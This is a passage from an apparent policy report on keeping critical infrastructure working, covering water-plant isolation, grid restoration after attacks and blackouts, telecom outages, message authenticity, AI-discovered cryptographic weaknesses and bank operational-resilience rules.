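The fifth step is to build places where staff can safely cut the connections. The Australian Signals Directorate distinguishes separation, where the control network shares no active equipment with other networks, from isolation, the ability to disconnect the control network and keep working. Separation has to come first. The company buys the plant its own network switches, password server, clock and backups. Dividing one shared switch by software is cheaper, but the Directorate accepts this only as a stopgap, because an intruder who takes over the switch can undo the division. The reservoirs have no private cable, so the company encrypts their signals with dedicated devices and treats the mobile network as hostile.

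Finally, the company writes and tests a plan for cutting connections in stages. The stages below follow the guide's example of an electricity company, with invented triggers:

| Stage | What the company cuts | Trigger | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logins from outside the site | A national warning about attacks on water companies | Engineers have to drive in at night |
| 2 | Logins to the controls from office computers on site | An attack on a company with the same controllers | Staff have to go to the control room to change a setting |
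| 3 | Every link between the office and control networks | An intruder in the office network | Staff copy readings out by hand |
| 4 | Less important links to other utilities' control systems | A break-in at one of those utilities | Staff arrange pumping times with the electricity company by phone |
| 5 | All remaining outside links | Signs of an intruder near the controls | Staff visit the reservoirs and pumping stations |

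Operators can justify the early stages on a warning alone, and these stages would already have closed the route through the supplier's modem. The guide recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one pump may not reveal what the others depend on. It also recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan, since a copy on the office server may be unavailable when it is needed. Once the plant is isolated, staff have to keep checking that nobody has reconnected it by accident, for instance by plugging in a laptop that is also on the office network.

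### What isolation costs

The last stage needs a lot of staff time because it removes remote monitoring. If each of the 16 outlying sites needs two visits a day, at 45 minutes a visit including the drive, the company needs 24 hours of work a day, or three eight-hour shifts. Over 90 days that is 270 shifts, which would take at least five people who know how to run a pumping station and do nothing else. Few operators are ready to work this way for the 90 days in the Australian target. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security* (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents thought their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours.

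Isolation also creates security problems. Software goes without updates, outside experts can't see what is happening, and staff carry files in on USB sticks that may be infected. A data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction, can send some readings out without letting commands in. It doesn't suit all equipment, because some systems stop working if they get no reply to their messages.

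An intruder who is already inside a company's systems may be able to do damage even after the company disconnects them from outside networks. McLaughlin describes Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China that US officials say has hidden in American infrastructure for years. If such a group had planted code to stop the pumps on a certain date, disconnecting the systems would not stop the code from running. So the company also needs clean copies of its software and the ability to rebuild its controllers from them.

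John Strand, who owns a security company, objects that some old systems can't be isolated without serious operational problems, and that people who write such advice often don't know what these plants are like. The guide partly allows for this by recommending that operators that depend on the internet or on scattered sites have stronger protection at the boundary and the ability to rebuild quickly. The best time to avoid the problem is before connecting anything. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, told McLaughlin that he had kept internet-connected technology out of his own plant because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise.

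### Restoring power by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had broken into the companies' networks months earlier through infected email attachments and stolen the passwords that staff used to log in remotely. That afternoon they opened the breakers at dozens of substations while operators watched the cursors move on their screens. They also wiped computers, flooded a call centre with calls, and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers again from the control room.

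The companies sent crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. Computers and communications took much longer to repair, and staff had to operate parts of the network manually for months. This is the best evidence that manual operation can defeat a serious attack on a grid. It worked because the substations had manual switches and the companies had crews who knew how to use them. A company that has since automated its substations and let such crews go might recover more slowly from the same attack.

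### Restarting a dead grid

In Ukraine, the surrounding grid still had power, so crews could reconnect to it. A total blackout is harder to reverse because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any.

The electricity grid in mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, but not because of an attack. Investigators for Europe's grid operators found that the voltage rose too high and protection systems disconnected generators, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more disconnections. Each disconnection may have made sense for that generator, but together they brought down the grid in seconds. Operators brought electricity in from France and Morocco and started hydroelectric stations that can run without outside power. Portugal's transmission grid was back in about 12 hours and Spain's in about 16.

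A black start is the process of restarting a grid after a total blackout. Suppose operators begin with a 200-megawatt hydroelectric station and can connect demand equal to 5% of the running capacity at a time without upsetting the grid's frequency. They connect 10 megawatts of customers, wait five minutes for the system to settle, and connect 10 more. After an hour they have restored 120 megawatts. If they then use some of that power to start a 400-megawatt gas station, the running capacity rises to 600 megawatts and they can connect 30 megawatts at a time, or up to 360 megawatts an hour. The first stations matter most, and losing one can set back the whole restoration.

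The operators also have to allow for a surge in demand. When power returns to a suburb that normally uses 10 megawatts, all its refrigerators and heaters start at once, and it may draw 15 or 20. If the operators planned for only 10, the surge could overload the small grid and black it out again.

The Iberian recovery shows that a black start can work on the scale of a whole country, but an attack could make it slower. Spanish engineers could generally trust their instruments, and neighbouring countries had working grids. After an attack, engineers would first have to establish which controls were safe to use, and the attacker might try again while the grid was still fragile. Governments can set a recovery standard that applies whatever the cause of the blackout. Britain has told its grid operator that, by the end of 2026, it must be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours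 and all demand within five days.

| | Ukraine, 2015 | Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Braham, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Cyberattack | Runaway voltage | Cyberattack |
| Who lost supply or was at risk | About 225,000 customers | Almost everyone on the mainland | About 1,700 residents |
| Main recovery | Up to 6 hours | About 12 to 16 hours | A couple of hours |
| What made it possible | Crews closing breakers by hand | Neighbouring grids and stations that start themselves | A full tank and a manual pump |

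### Spare transformers and priority customers

None of these recoveries required replacing large equipment, which can take years. A large transformer, which raises or lowers the voltage between parts of the grid, can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Factories build most of them to order, and a buyer may wait two years or more. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners tested a faster option, using three smaller transformers to do the job of one large one. They moved the three from St Louis to Houston and had them working in less than a week.

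Electricity companies can afford spare transformers more easily if they share them. Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance a year of losing a transformer of the same design. If the failures are independent, three shared spares would cover every loss in all but about one year in a thousand, and would cost much less than ten separate spares. But if an attacker destroyed five transformers in one night, two companies would have to wait for replacements to be built. A government planning for attacks therefore needs a larger stock than it would for accidents alone, and companies are unlikely to buy that stock on their own.

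Operators also have to decide whom to reconnect first. Hospitals are an obvious priority, but so are some less visible customers that the grid itself depends on. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, electricity companies cut off districts to save the grid, which also cut power to equipment that supplied gas to power stations and made the electricity shortage worse. Many of the gas companies had never registered their sites as critical. The second step of CI Fortify would produce a correct list of critical customers, which costs almost nothing compared with a transformer.

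### AI as part of the machinery

Utilities are also coming to depend on AI. They use it to balance load and spot unusual behaviour on the grid, according to HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure*. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* reports that they also use AI in control-room dashboards and, more recently, have used groups of AI agents to help staff make decisions. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with.

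An AI system can be accurate on average and still fail on the days that matter most. Suppose a grid has a typical demand of 10,000 megawatts and a reserve of 500. An AI forecast is wrong by 1% on 360 days of the year, but on the five coldest days, which are unlike most of its training data, it is 8% too low. Its average error is only 1.1%. The utility's old method is wrong by 2% every day, but that is 200 megawatts, which the reserve can always cover. The AI's error on a cold day is 800 megawatts, which leaves the grid 300 short, and operators have to cut off power to some customers. The utility should test the model on its worst days, and could keep running the old method beside it and buy extra reserve when the two disagree.

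Other failures come from outside the model. An attacker could feed it false readings. A faulty update could reach every utility that uses the same product, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers. And if the model runs in a distant data centre, a company that disconnects its plant from outside networks loses the model when its staff are busiest.

AI also depends on power, water and telecommunications, as Pendleton and colleagues point out. After a blackout, a grid operator could be unable to restart the grid if doing so required an AI system in a data centre that had no power. Data centres can also disturb the grid directly. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 of them to switch to their own backup supplies almost at once. Demand on the grid suddenly fell by 1,500 megawatts, and operators had to step in to bring the voltage down.

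A utility needs an independent fallback for each AI system it adopts. A separate controller can enforce fixed limits, such as a maximum safe chlorine dose, whatever the AI instructs. Simpler software on a local machine can take over scheduling the pumps. Staff can switch the AI off for a day to practise working without it and to check whether anyone still knows how. These measures are sensible extensions of existing engineering practice, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work with current AI.

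Staffing may be the hardest part to preserve. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace workers, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene. The water company that needs five spare people to survive three months of isolation may have saved money by replacing those people. Pendleton and colleagues argue for acting now, before the systems become too costly to change.

### What the security industry recommends

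The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, makes 18 recommendations to the US Congress and administration. They cover basic security, using AI to defend industrial equipment, and keeping services running during a disruption. Specific proposals include tougher requirements for manufacturers to build secure products, protection for old equipment that nobody can patch, and money for operators that can't afford either. The coalition drew on four round tables with nearly 70 people from industry and government.

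Its members have a commercial interest in this advice. The founders in 2022 included Claroty, Honeywell, Nozomi Networks and Tenable, which sell security products for industrial equipment and would gain customers if the government paid for more of them. That doesn't make the advice wrong. Strand, who doubts that many operators can follow it, still calls it great advice. If anything, some of it reduces the industry's sales, because a town that changes its factory-set passwords and unplugs its modem has less need of a monitoring service. The same caution applies to *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026), because Lee heads Dragos, which sells such monitoring.

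The recommendations suit large utilities better than small ones, which may have nobody to install a new product or read its alerts. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, CyberScoop, 2026) proposes stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. Project Franklin, a pilot scheme, already sends volunteer security experts to rural water plants. DARPA is funding its organisers' work with Vanderbilt University on AI agents that would defend water controls in real time. These agents could watch a plant overnight, when a small town has no water operator on duty. They would need the same kind of fixed limits as any other AI in the plant.

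## How can governments keep communications working and trusted?

When the pump stopped in Braham, the town's request to save water could help only if residents received it and believed it. In any crisis, a government has to keep telephone and internet networks running and give people a way to tell which messages are real. Doing one does not ensure the other. For example, a forged evacuation order spreads fastest when the networks are working well.

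### The day Rogers went down

On 8 July 2022, more than 12 million customers of Rogers, one of Canada's three big telecommunications companies, lost mobile, home-phone and internet service in an outage that lasted about 26 hours. The cause was a change Rogers made to its own network, not an attack. Engineers were partway through a seven-phase upgrade of the core network, the central routers that direct all the company's traffic, when they deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached those routers. The routers received more than they could process and crashed. Rogers had rated the upgrade as high risk but lowered the rating after the earlier phases went well.

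A single point of failure is a part whose loss stops the whole system. At Rogers, mobile and fixed services shared one core network, so one mistake took down both. The engineers could not log in to see what had gone wrong because their management tools ran over the same core, and many could not call their colleagues because they had Rogers phones. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

Emergency calls failed because Rogers's masts were still transmitting. A phone that finds no signal from its own operator will make an emergency call over any network in range, but many phones stayed connected to Rogers's masts and did not switch to another network.

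Within two months, the Canadian government had persuaded the main operators to sign an agreement on emergency roaming, mutual assistance and telling the public about outages. Rogers promised to build separate cores for its mobile and fixed services, at a cost of at least C$250 million.

### Roaming, batteries, cables and satellites

Emergency roaming lets customers of a failed network use a rival's masts. Ukraine's operators set it up within two weeks of Russia's invasion in 2022. It works well when masts are down, but less well when the core network is down, because the rival normally has to check each SIM card with the customer's own operator. In December 2023, attackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off about 24 million customers. Many had to buy a rival's SIM card to reconnect.

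The rivals also need enough spare capacity to take on a failed operator's customers. Suppose an operator with 10 million customers fails, and its two rivals have 7 million each and run at 70% of capacity at busy times. Taking on all 10 million would push the rivals to 120%. Calls and texts use far less capacity than video, so the rivals could probably serve everyone if they carried only calls and texts for the added customers. Regulators and operators can agree on that limit beforehand.

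Mobile masts need electricity, and many people in Spain and Portugal lost service during the 2025 blackout as batteries ran down. A mast that draws 3 kilowatts and has a 12 kilowatt-hour battery can run for four hours without mains power. If the operator switches off the fast data channels, the draw might fall to 1 kilowatt, and the same battery would last 12 hours. In longer outages, masts need generators and people to refuel them. California requires mobile operators to have 72 hours of backup power in areas of high fire risk, but applying that standard to every rooftop mast in a city would be expensive.

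Undersea cables carry nearly all data between continents. About 150 to 200 faults occur each year, mostly from fishing gear and anchors. These cause little disruption in countries with many cables, but Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption broke it in January 2022, and repairs took about five weeks. To locate a break, engineers send a pulse of light down the fibre and calculate the distance from the time the reflection takes to return. A ship then hauls up the two ends and joins them with a new piece of cable.

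There are few such ships. If one ship serves a region and each repair takes two weeks, an attacker who cuts five cables on the same night leaves the last one broken for ten weeks. Governments can shorten such outages by approving permits in advance, paying for a ship on standby and encouraging companies to land cables in different places.

Satellites can connect a place that has lost both its cable and its masts, but they carry much less traffic, so someone has to decide in advance which services, such as hospitals or banks, get priority. Satellite networks are also targets for attack. About an hour before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network, which Ukraine's army used. The same attack cut remote monitoring of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany.

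### Intruders who leave the network running

An operator can also lose control of its network without any customer noticing. By the end of 2024, US officials had counted at least nine American telecommunications companies hacked by Salt Typhoon, a group they link to the Chinese state. The group collected records of who had called whom, listened to some calls of people in politics, and got into the systems companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. At one company, a single administrator's account gave access to more than 100,000 routers, which least privilege should prevent.

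CISA responded by advising senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted apps, where only the sender and recipient hold the keys, so an intruder in the network can't read the messages they intercept. This was sensible advice, but it doesn't protect the network itself. An intruder who can reconfigure routers to spy could probably also switch them off.

Britain makes many of the necessary precautions compulsory. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 obliges operators to identify security risks, reduce them and prepare for break-ins, and regulations that took effect in October 2022 specify how. An operator must protect the tools that control its network, check its suppliers and monitor for unusual activity. It must install security fixes within 14 days or record why it needs longer. It must also be able to run its network without relying on people, equipment or stored data abroad. A code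 of practice sets deadlines between 2024 and 2028, with the earliest for the largest companies. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine an operator up to 10% of its turnover, or £100,000 a day while a violation continues.

These duties target the weaknesses that Salt Typhoon exploited, but there is little public evidence yet on whether they have reduced break-ins. In the United States, by contrast, the regulator ruled in January 2025 that carriers had a legal duty to secure their networks, but withdrew the ruling that November in favour of voluntary commitments.

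### Proving where a message came from

As fakes improve, people become less able to judge whether a voice or video is real by its quality. Checking where it came from is more dependable, and governments can help with this in four main ways.

| Measure | What a valid one establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed phone call | A phone company vouches for the caller's right to use the number | Whether the voice is real, or the caller honest |
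| Provenance label on a video | A certain camera, program or publisher signed the file, and nobody has altered it since | Whether someone staged the scene; whether an unlabelled video is fake |
| Emergency alert | A transmitter sent it to every phone in the area | Whether an official meant to send it, or an attacker ran the transmitter |
| Statement on a ministry's usual channel | Someone with access to the channel posted it | Whether the ministry has its facts right |

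In the American system for signing calls, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company attaches a digital signature and a grade to the call, and the recipient's company checks the signature. The top grade means that the signing company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number, while the lowest means only that the call entered its network from elsewhere. Signatures can be lost when a call passes through older equipment.

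A caller ID signature is only as reliable as the checks made by the company that signs the call. The calls that imitated President Biden in New Hampshire displayed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, and they carried the top grade of signature. Lingo Telecom, which signed them, had not checked whether its customer had a right to use the number, and later paid $1 million to settle the case. A fraudster who legitimately rents a number also gets a valid signature. Calling back on a published number is therefore still a better way to verify an order to close a school than relying on the signature.

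Provenance labels have similar limits. The leading standard, Content Credentials, attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited. Many websites remove this record when users upload a file, so for years most genuine videos will have no label. The labels can also be wrong. In 2025 a photographer found that one Nikon camera could sign an image it had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued. A broadcaster can still use labels to show that a clip is the one it published, which is useful when somebody circulates a doctored version.

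### Alerts and prepared words

Emergency alerts use cell broadcast, in which a mast sends one message to every phone in range at once. This takes seconds and does not require anyone's number. Text messages go to each number separately, so a system that can send 1,000 texts a second takes about 17 minutes to reach a million people, and the network may already be congested with people calling their families.

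The danger of emergency alerts is that people may obey a false one. In January 2018 an official in Hawaii sent the whole state a warning of an incoming missile during a drill. The correction took 38 minutes to reach phones, partly because the state had no message ready for a false alarm. The governor knew within minutes that there was no missile, but was slow to say so on Twitter because he had forgotten his password. A year later, researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder showed that four small transmitters could send a fake presidential alert to most phones in a 50,000-seat stadium, because phones did not check alerts for a digital signature.

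Preparing statements in advance takes little effort and would have helped in Hawaii. A ministry can draft denials, corrections and holding messages, leaving gaps for the facts, and decide who may publish them outside office hours. In a good holding message, officials say what they know, what they don't know yet and when they will give the next update. Estonia's proposed 24-hour limit for disclosing incidents would be far too long for these statements.

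In early March 2022, Ukrainian officials warned that Russia might fake a video of President Zelensky surrendering. Two weeks later such a video appeared, and Zelensky responded within hours with a genuine video. The fake fooled few people, but it was poorly made, so the episode is only modest evidence that a warning would work against a good one. The response depended on Zelensky still having a channel that people recognised as his.

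### Sweden's psychological defence

Sweden has gone furthest in preparing the public. Its Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in 2022, identifies and counters foreign attempts to mislead or divide Swedes, and trains journalists, councils and other public bodies to recognise them. In late 2024 another agency sent a booklet, *In case of crisis or war*, to more than five million households. It asks people to be ready, if they can, to manage on their own for a week, with water, food, warmth and a battery radio for official broadcasts. It also explains how to check a source before sharing information.

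Sweden's government tells citizens in the booklet that if anyone attacks the country, any claim that resistance has ended is false. People who remember this can reject even a perfect deepfake of the prime minister announcing a surrender, without having to spot that it is fake. Governments can use this kind of advance denial for only a few statements. They can't declare every evacuation order false, for example, because some will be real. Denying surrender in advance would also constrain a government that did want to negotiate.

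The practical advice is useful whether or not the psychological part works. A family with a week's water and a radio can safely wait an hour for confirmation. Researchers have run trials of lessons in spotting misinformation, but a whole country's psychological defence is much harder to test.

### Who decides what is true?

An agency that counters falsehoods could come to treat criticism of the government as a falsehood. Singapore's 2019 law lets ministers order people to post a correction or remove a statement, and several orders have gone to opposition politicians. The US government announced a Disinformation Governance Board in April 2022, suspended it three weeks later after an outcry over free speech, and abolished it that summer. Governments also make honest mistakes, as several did about face masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

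Sweden limits the agency to foreign influence and keeps it out of domestic opinion, but the two are hard to separate. When accounts abroad spread the claim that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children, the agency called it a disinformation campaign, but some of the parents repeating the claim lived in Sweden and had real grievances about custody decisions.

A better safeguard is for governments to concentrate on authenticity. A ministry can show whether it issued an order without ruling on anyone else's speech, and newspapers remain free to criticise the order. Signed calls, labels and alerts all work this way. When officials dispute a factual claim, they can publish their evidence and leave the claim up. This is somewhat slower than deletion against a dangerous rumour, but every later government would inherit the power to delete.

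### The mathematics underneath

Both tasks depend on cryptography. Encryption keeps engineers' passwords and customers' messages secret as they cross a network. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If attackers could forge signatures, they could send routers a false software update, put a valid label on a fake video, or imitate a ministry's website well enough that a browser would accept it as genuine.

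These schemes rely for their security on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractically slow to reverse. RSA, the oldest common scheme, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve schemes use a different problem and much shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so in 2024 NIST published "post-quantum" replacements, including ML-KEM for agreeing secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. These two rely on the difficulty of finding the point closest to a given spot in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

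### Two discoveries in one week

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattices that unreleased Claude models had found. The most prominent is a new quantum attack on structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes keys smaller and which ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers who saw the work two weeks early, gives its running time for a lattice built from a fixed number of blocks, each of size n, as

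n^O(log n)

Ignoring the constants, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from about 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. For a typical exponential attack, it would rise from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹². So making the blocks bigger adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

The constants matter a great deal in practice, since CIRG found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need less computation, and even those are impossible to carry out. The standards also get stronger by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, so the speed-up does not apply to them directly. The panel expects the attack to improve, but it still recommends moving to the new standards because a quantum computer would break the old schemes far more easily. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers,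 and some of its other results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

More urgent news came two days later, when the US National Security Agency, or NSA (2026), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA and two other agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

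British officials gave the same assurance. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC called the discovery new and valid, but did not expect criminals to be able to use it. NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

No official has named the weakened schemes. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) looks at which schemes the NSA tells people to abandon and which it accepts for now, and infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. In its guidance, the NSA tells operators of secret networks to remove several methods that are common on websites and in signed software, but as Matishak and Martin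 point out, it does not call them broken, and the government does not currently approve any of them for those networks. If Valsorda is right, caller authentication has a problem, because STIR/SHAKEN signs calls with a 256-bit elliptic curve.

Soghoian (2026), a privacy and security researcher, objects in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the secrecy leaves the public to guess and that carrying out a big upgrade in a panic is expensive. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST speak for it instead of a spy agency. The case for silence is that naming a scheme tells rival laboratories where to look. But a specialist published a likely answer within hours of the advisory, so the silence may mostly have kept the name from hospitals and water companies, which need it to decide what to replace first. Soghoian also reports that the NSA has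 halted the companies' AI research on cryptography, and argues that such a ban is unwise and will not work. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

### How to replace a broken scheme

Replacing weak cryptography has usually been slow. Cryptographers showed in 2005 that SHA-1, a function used in digital signatures, was weaker than it should be, but browsers didn't stop accepting it for websites until 2017. The 90 days that software makers usually get to fix a flaw would be far too short for this kind of replacement.

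Secrets need attention before anyone can break the scheme, because eavesdroppers can record encrypted traffic now and read it later. Data is at risk if

years it must stay secret + years needed to migrate > years until someone can break the scheme

Suppose a health service must keep records secret for 20 years and needs 5 years to migrate to new encryption, but attackers can break its current encryption in 10 years. A record sent today would become readable 10 years too early, and one sent just before the migration ends, 15 years too early. Attackers can forge digital signatures only after the break, so many organisations put off replacing them. Valsorda now considers that work urgent too.

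The NSA's three steps are to list where an organisation uses cryptography, assess the risk, and start with what matters most. For a telecommunications company, the list would include staff logins, links between masts, call signatures and the keys that routers use to check their software. The router keys are the hardest to replace because manufacturers often build them permanently into a chip, so the owner may have to buy a new device. Governments can at least stop adding to the problem by refusing to buy equipment that lacks post-quantum signatures. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a 1 January deadline in the rules for US national security systems.

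The new schemes could also fail, so owners should be able to replace them through a setting or an update. Engineers call this cryptographic agility, and NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats it as part of the migration. An agile system needs spare memory and processing power, since a signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the elliptic-curve signature on a phone call. The owner also has to switch off the old scheme everywhere, or an attacker may trick two machines into using it again.

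Hybrids give further protection by combining two schemes, so an attacker has to break both. Major browsers already combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM when they agree keys, so this traffic should stay secret even if the curve is broken. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. CIRG also wants NIST to standardise more schemes based on different mathematics, even if they are slower, so that replacements are available when a quick switch is needed.

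After a flaw was found in its identity cards in 2017, Estonia carried out an emergency replacement of the cards' cryptographic keys on a national scale. Holders could exchange their RSA keys for elliptic-curve ones online or at an office because the chips already supported both schemes. A country could rehearse this kind of replacement by choosing one service a year, declaring its cryptographic scheme broken, and timing how long staff take to move the service to another scheme.

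Governments are still allowing years for the move to post-quantum cryptography. Matishak and Martin report that the US government must move its most important systems to post-quantum key agreement by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and everything else by 2035. The NCSC has not brought forward Britain's deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

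## How can governments keep payments and banks working?

A bank with sound encryption and a working network can still fail its customers if it loses its records of who owns what or helps a thief move their money. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system that was not ready. No attack was involved, but up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts, some for weeks. That summer, British regulators began work on rules that assume such failures will happen and limit how long they may last.

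### How long can a service be down?

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks and insurers. Under its *Operational resilience* (2022), a bank first identifies its important business services, the ones whose failure could threaten the bank or, at the largest banks, the country's financial stability. These are services to people outside the bank, such as sending payments. Payroll is internal, so it doesn't qualify, but the bank must protect any internal step that an important service needs, such as the risk check before a trade.

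For each service, the bank sets an impact tolerance, the longest or worst disruption it will accept. Every tolerance needs a time limit, and the bank can add other limits, such as a minimum share of normal capacity. The bank must stay within the tolerance even on its busiest days. Managers must assume the disruption will happen, however unlikely, so they can't accept a two-week outage because it seems improbable. They also don't have to guess an attacker's intentions, the step where the counter-terrorism risk formula goes wrong.

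The bank then maps the people, technology, data, buildings and suppliers behind each service, and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios. If it couldn't, it has to fix the problem and can't excuse itself by blaming a supplier. The Stack, a technology news site, gives the deadline for all this as 31 March 2025.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which protects consumers, instead asks when customers would suffer intolerable harm, so a bank may have two tolerances for one service. Banks choose their own tolerances, and a cautious manager might pick one that the bank already meets. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks after the financial system as a whole, sets a common standard only for payments, according to the Bank's *Financial Stability in Focus*. It expects critical payments to go through by the end of the day they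 are due.

### A cyberattack on payday

A bank might name everyday payments as an important service. If its managers decided that some customers would miss rent or go without food after 12 hours without payments, they would set the tolerance at 12 hours. They would then map the systems that payments depend on: the phone app, the login system, the ledger of balances, the fraud-screening software and the link to Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant payment system. Finally, they would rehearse their response to an attack that scrambles the ledger on payday.

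| Task | First rehearsal | After improvements |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the attack and stop the service | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Rebuild the ledger | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Check balances against Faster Payments' records | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Restart in stages | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 14 hours | 9 hours |

The bank fails the first rehearsal by two hours. It passes the next one because it has bought a clean standby system, which cuts the time to rebuild. It keeps the four hours of checking because paying out money based on wrong balances could be worse than staying closed. The PRA accepts that a bank with doubtful data may be right to stay closed beyond its tolerance.

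After a payment system restarts, payments are still delayed until it clears the queue. If 50,000 payments arrive each hour during a nine-hour outage, 450,000 are waiting when the system restarts. If it can then process 100,000 an hour, it needs another nine hours to catch up, because 50,000 new payments still arrive each hour. Customers therefore face delays for 18 hours. A bank that measures only the time to restart would count only the first nine, which is a good reason to set a limit on late payments as well.

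### British and European rules

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in application since January 2025, has the same purpose but puts more weight on procedure.

| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The service that customers receive | The technology that a firm depends on |
| Causes covered | Any, including floods and strikes | Failures of information and communication technology |
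| Main duty | Stay within impact tolerances | Follow common rules on technology risk, incident reports, testing and supplier contracts |
| Critical suppliers | The Treasury names them, and the financial regulators set rules for them | European authorities name and oversee them |

A firm under DORA must report a major incident within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of learning about it. Such rules are easier to enforce than the British approach, in which each bank chooses its own tolerance for disruption, but the British approach copes better with causes that rule-makers did not foresee. There is little evidence yet on which approach reduces disruption more.

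Both had to deal with suppliers because a bank can't repair a supplier's data centre. In October 2025, a fault at an Amazon cloud site in Virginia disrupted the apps of the British banks Lloyds and Halifax. A month later, the European authorities named 19 critical technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Overseers can inspect these companies, recommend changes and fine those that refuse to cooperate. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using it temporarily, though few banks could do so quickly. Britain has been slower to name its own list. According to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), commentators in July 2026 still expected major AI and cloud companies to be on it.

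### A warning without new rules

In May 2026 the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said in a joint statement that the cyber capabilities of current frontier AI models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at much greater speed and scale and at lower cost. They expect the risks to grow. AISI's results on undefended networks support much of this, but do not show how a model would fare against a bank's security team.

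The statement asks firms to act in five areas. Boards should understand the danger well enough to direct spending, particularly on systems their makers no longer support, and should consider whether they have the right insurance. Technical staff should be able to rank and repair large numbers of flaws quickly. Firms should know which outside software and services they run, including open-source code, because suppliers may announce many flaws at once. They should limit what an attacker can reach and consider automated defences that work at the attacker's speed. Finally, they should be able to respond and recover quickly.

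According to a footnote, the statement is not meant to introduce new expectations. A bank that ignores it therefore breaks no new rule, although a supervisor could still act under the existing ones. Under those rules, the PRA accepts that rapid technological change may be a reason for a bank to exceed its tolerance while it catches up. A bank could argue that AI is such a change, but that argument gets weaker as more time passes after the warning.

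### Paying people to break in

Regulators can test a bank's defences through simulated attacks. In CBEST, the Bank of England's testing programme, an intelligence company studies which attackers are likely to target a particular bank and how they work. Testers then imitate those attackers on the bank's live systems, and only a few of its staff know about the test. Afterwards, the bank plans how to fix the weaknesses the testers exploited. The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework follows the same method, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires the most important financial firms to take such a test at least every three years.

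The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments. Testers got in and moved around by exploiting unpatched machines, weak passwords, accounts with too much access and poorly segmented networks. Some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open folders. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling, which would help an attacker using a cloned voice. At other firms, badly tuned alarms missed the early stages of the attack.

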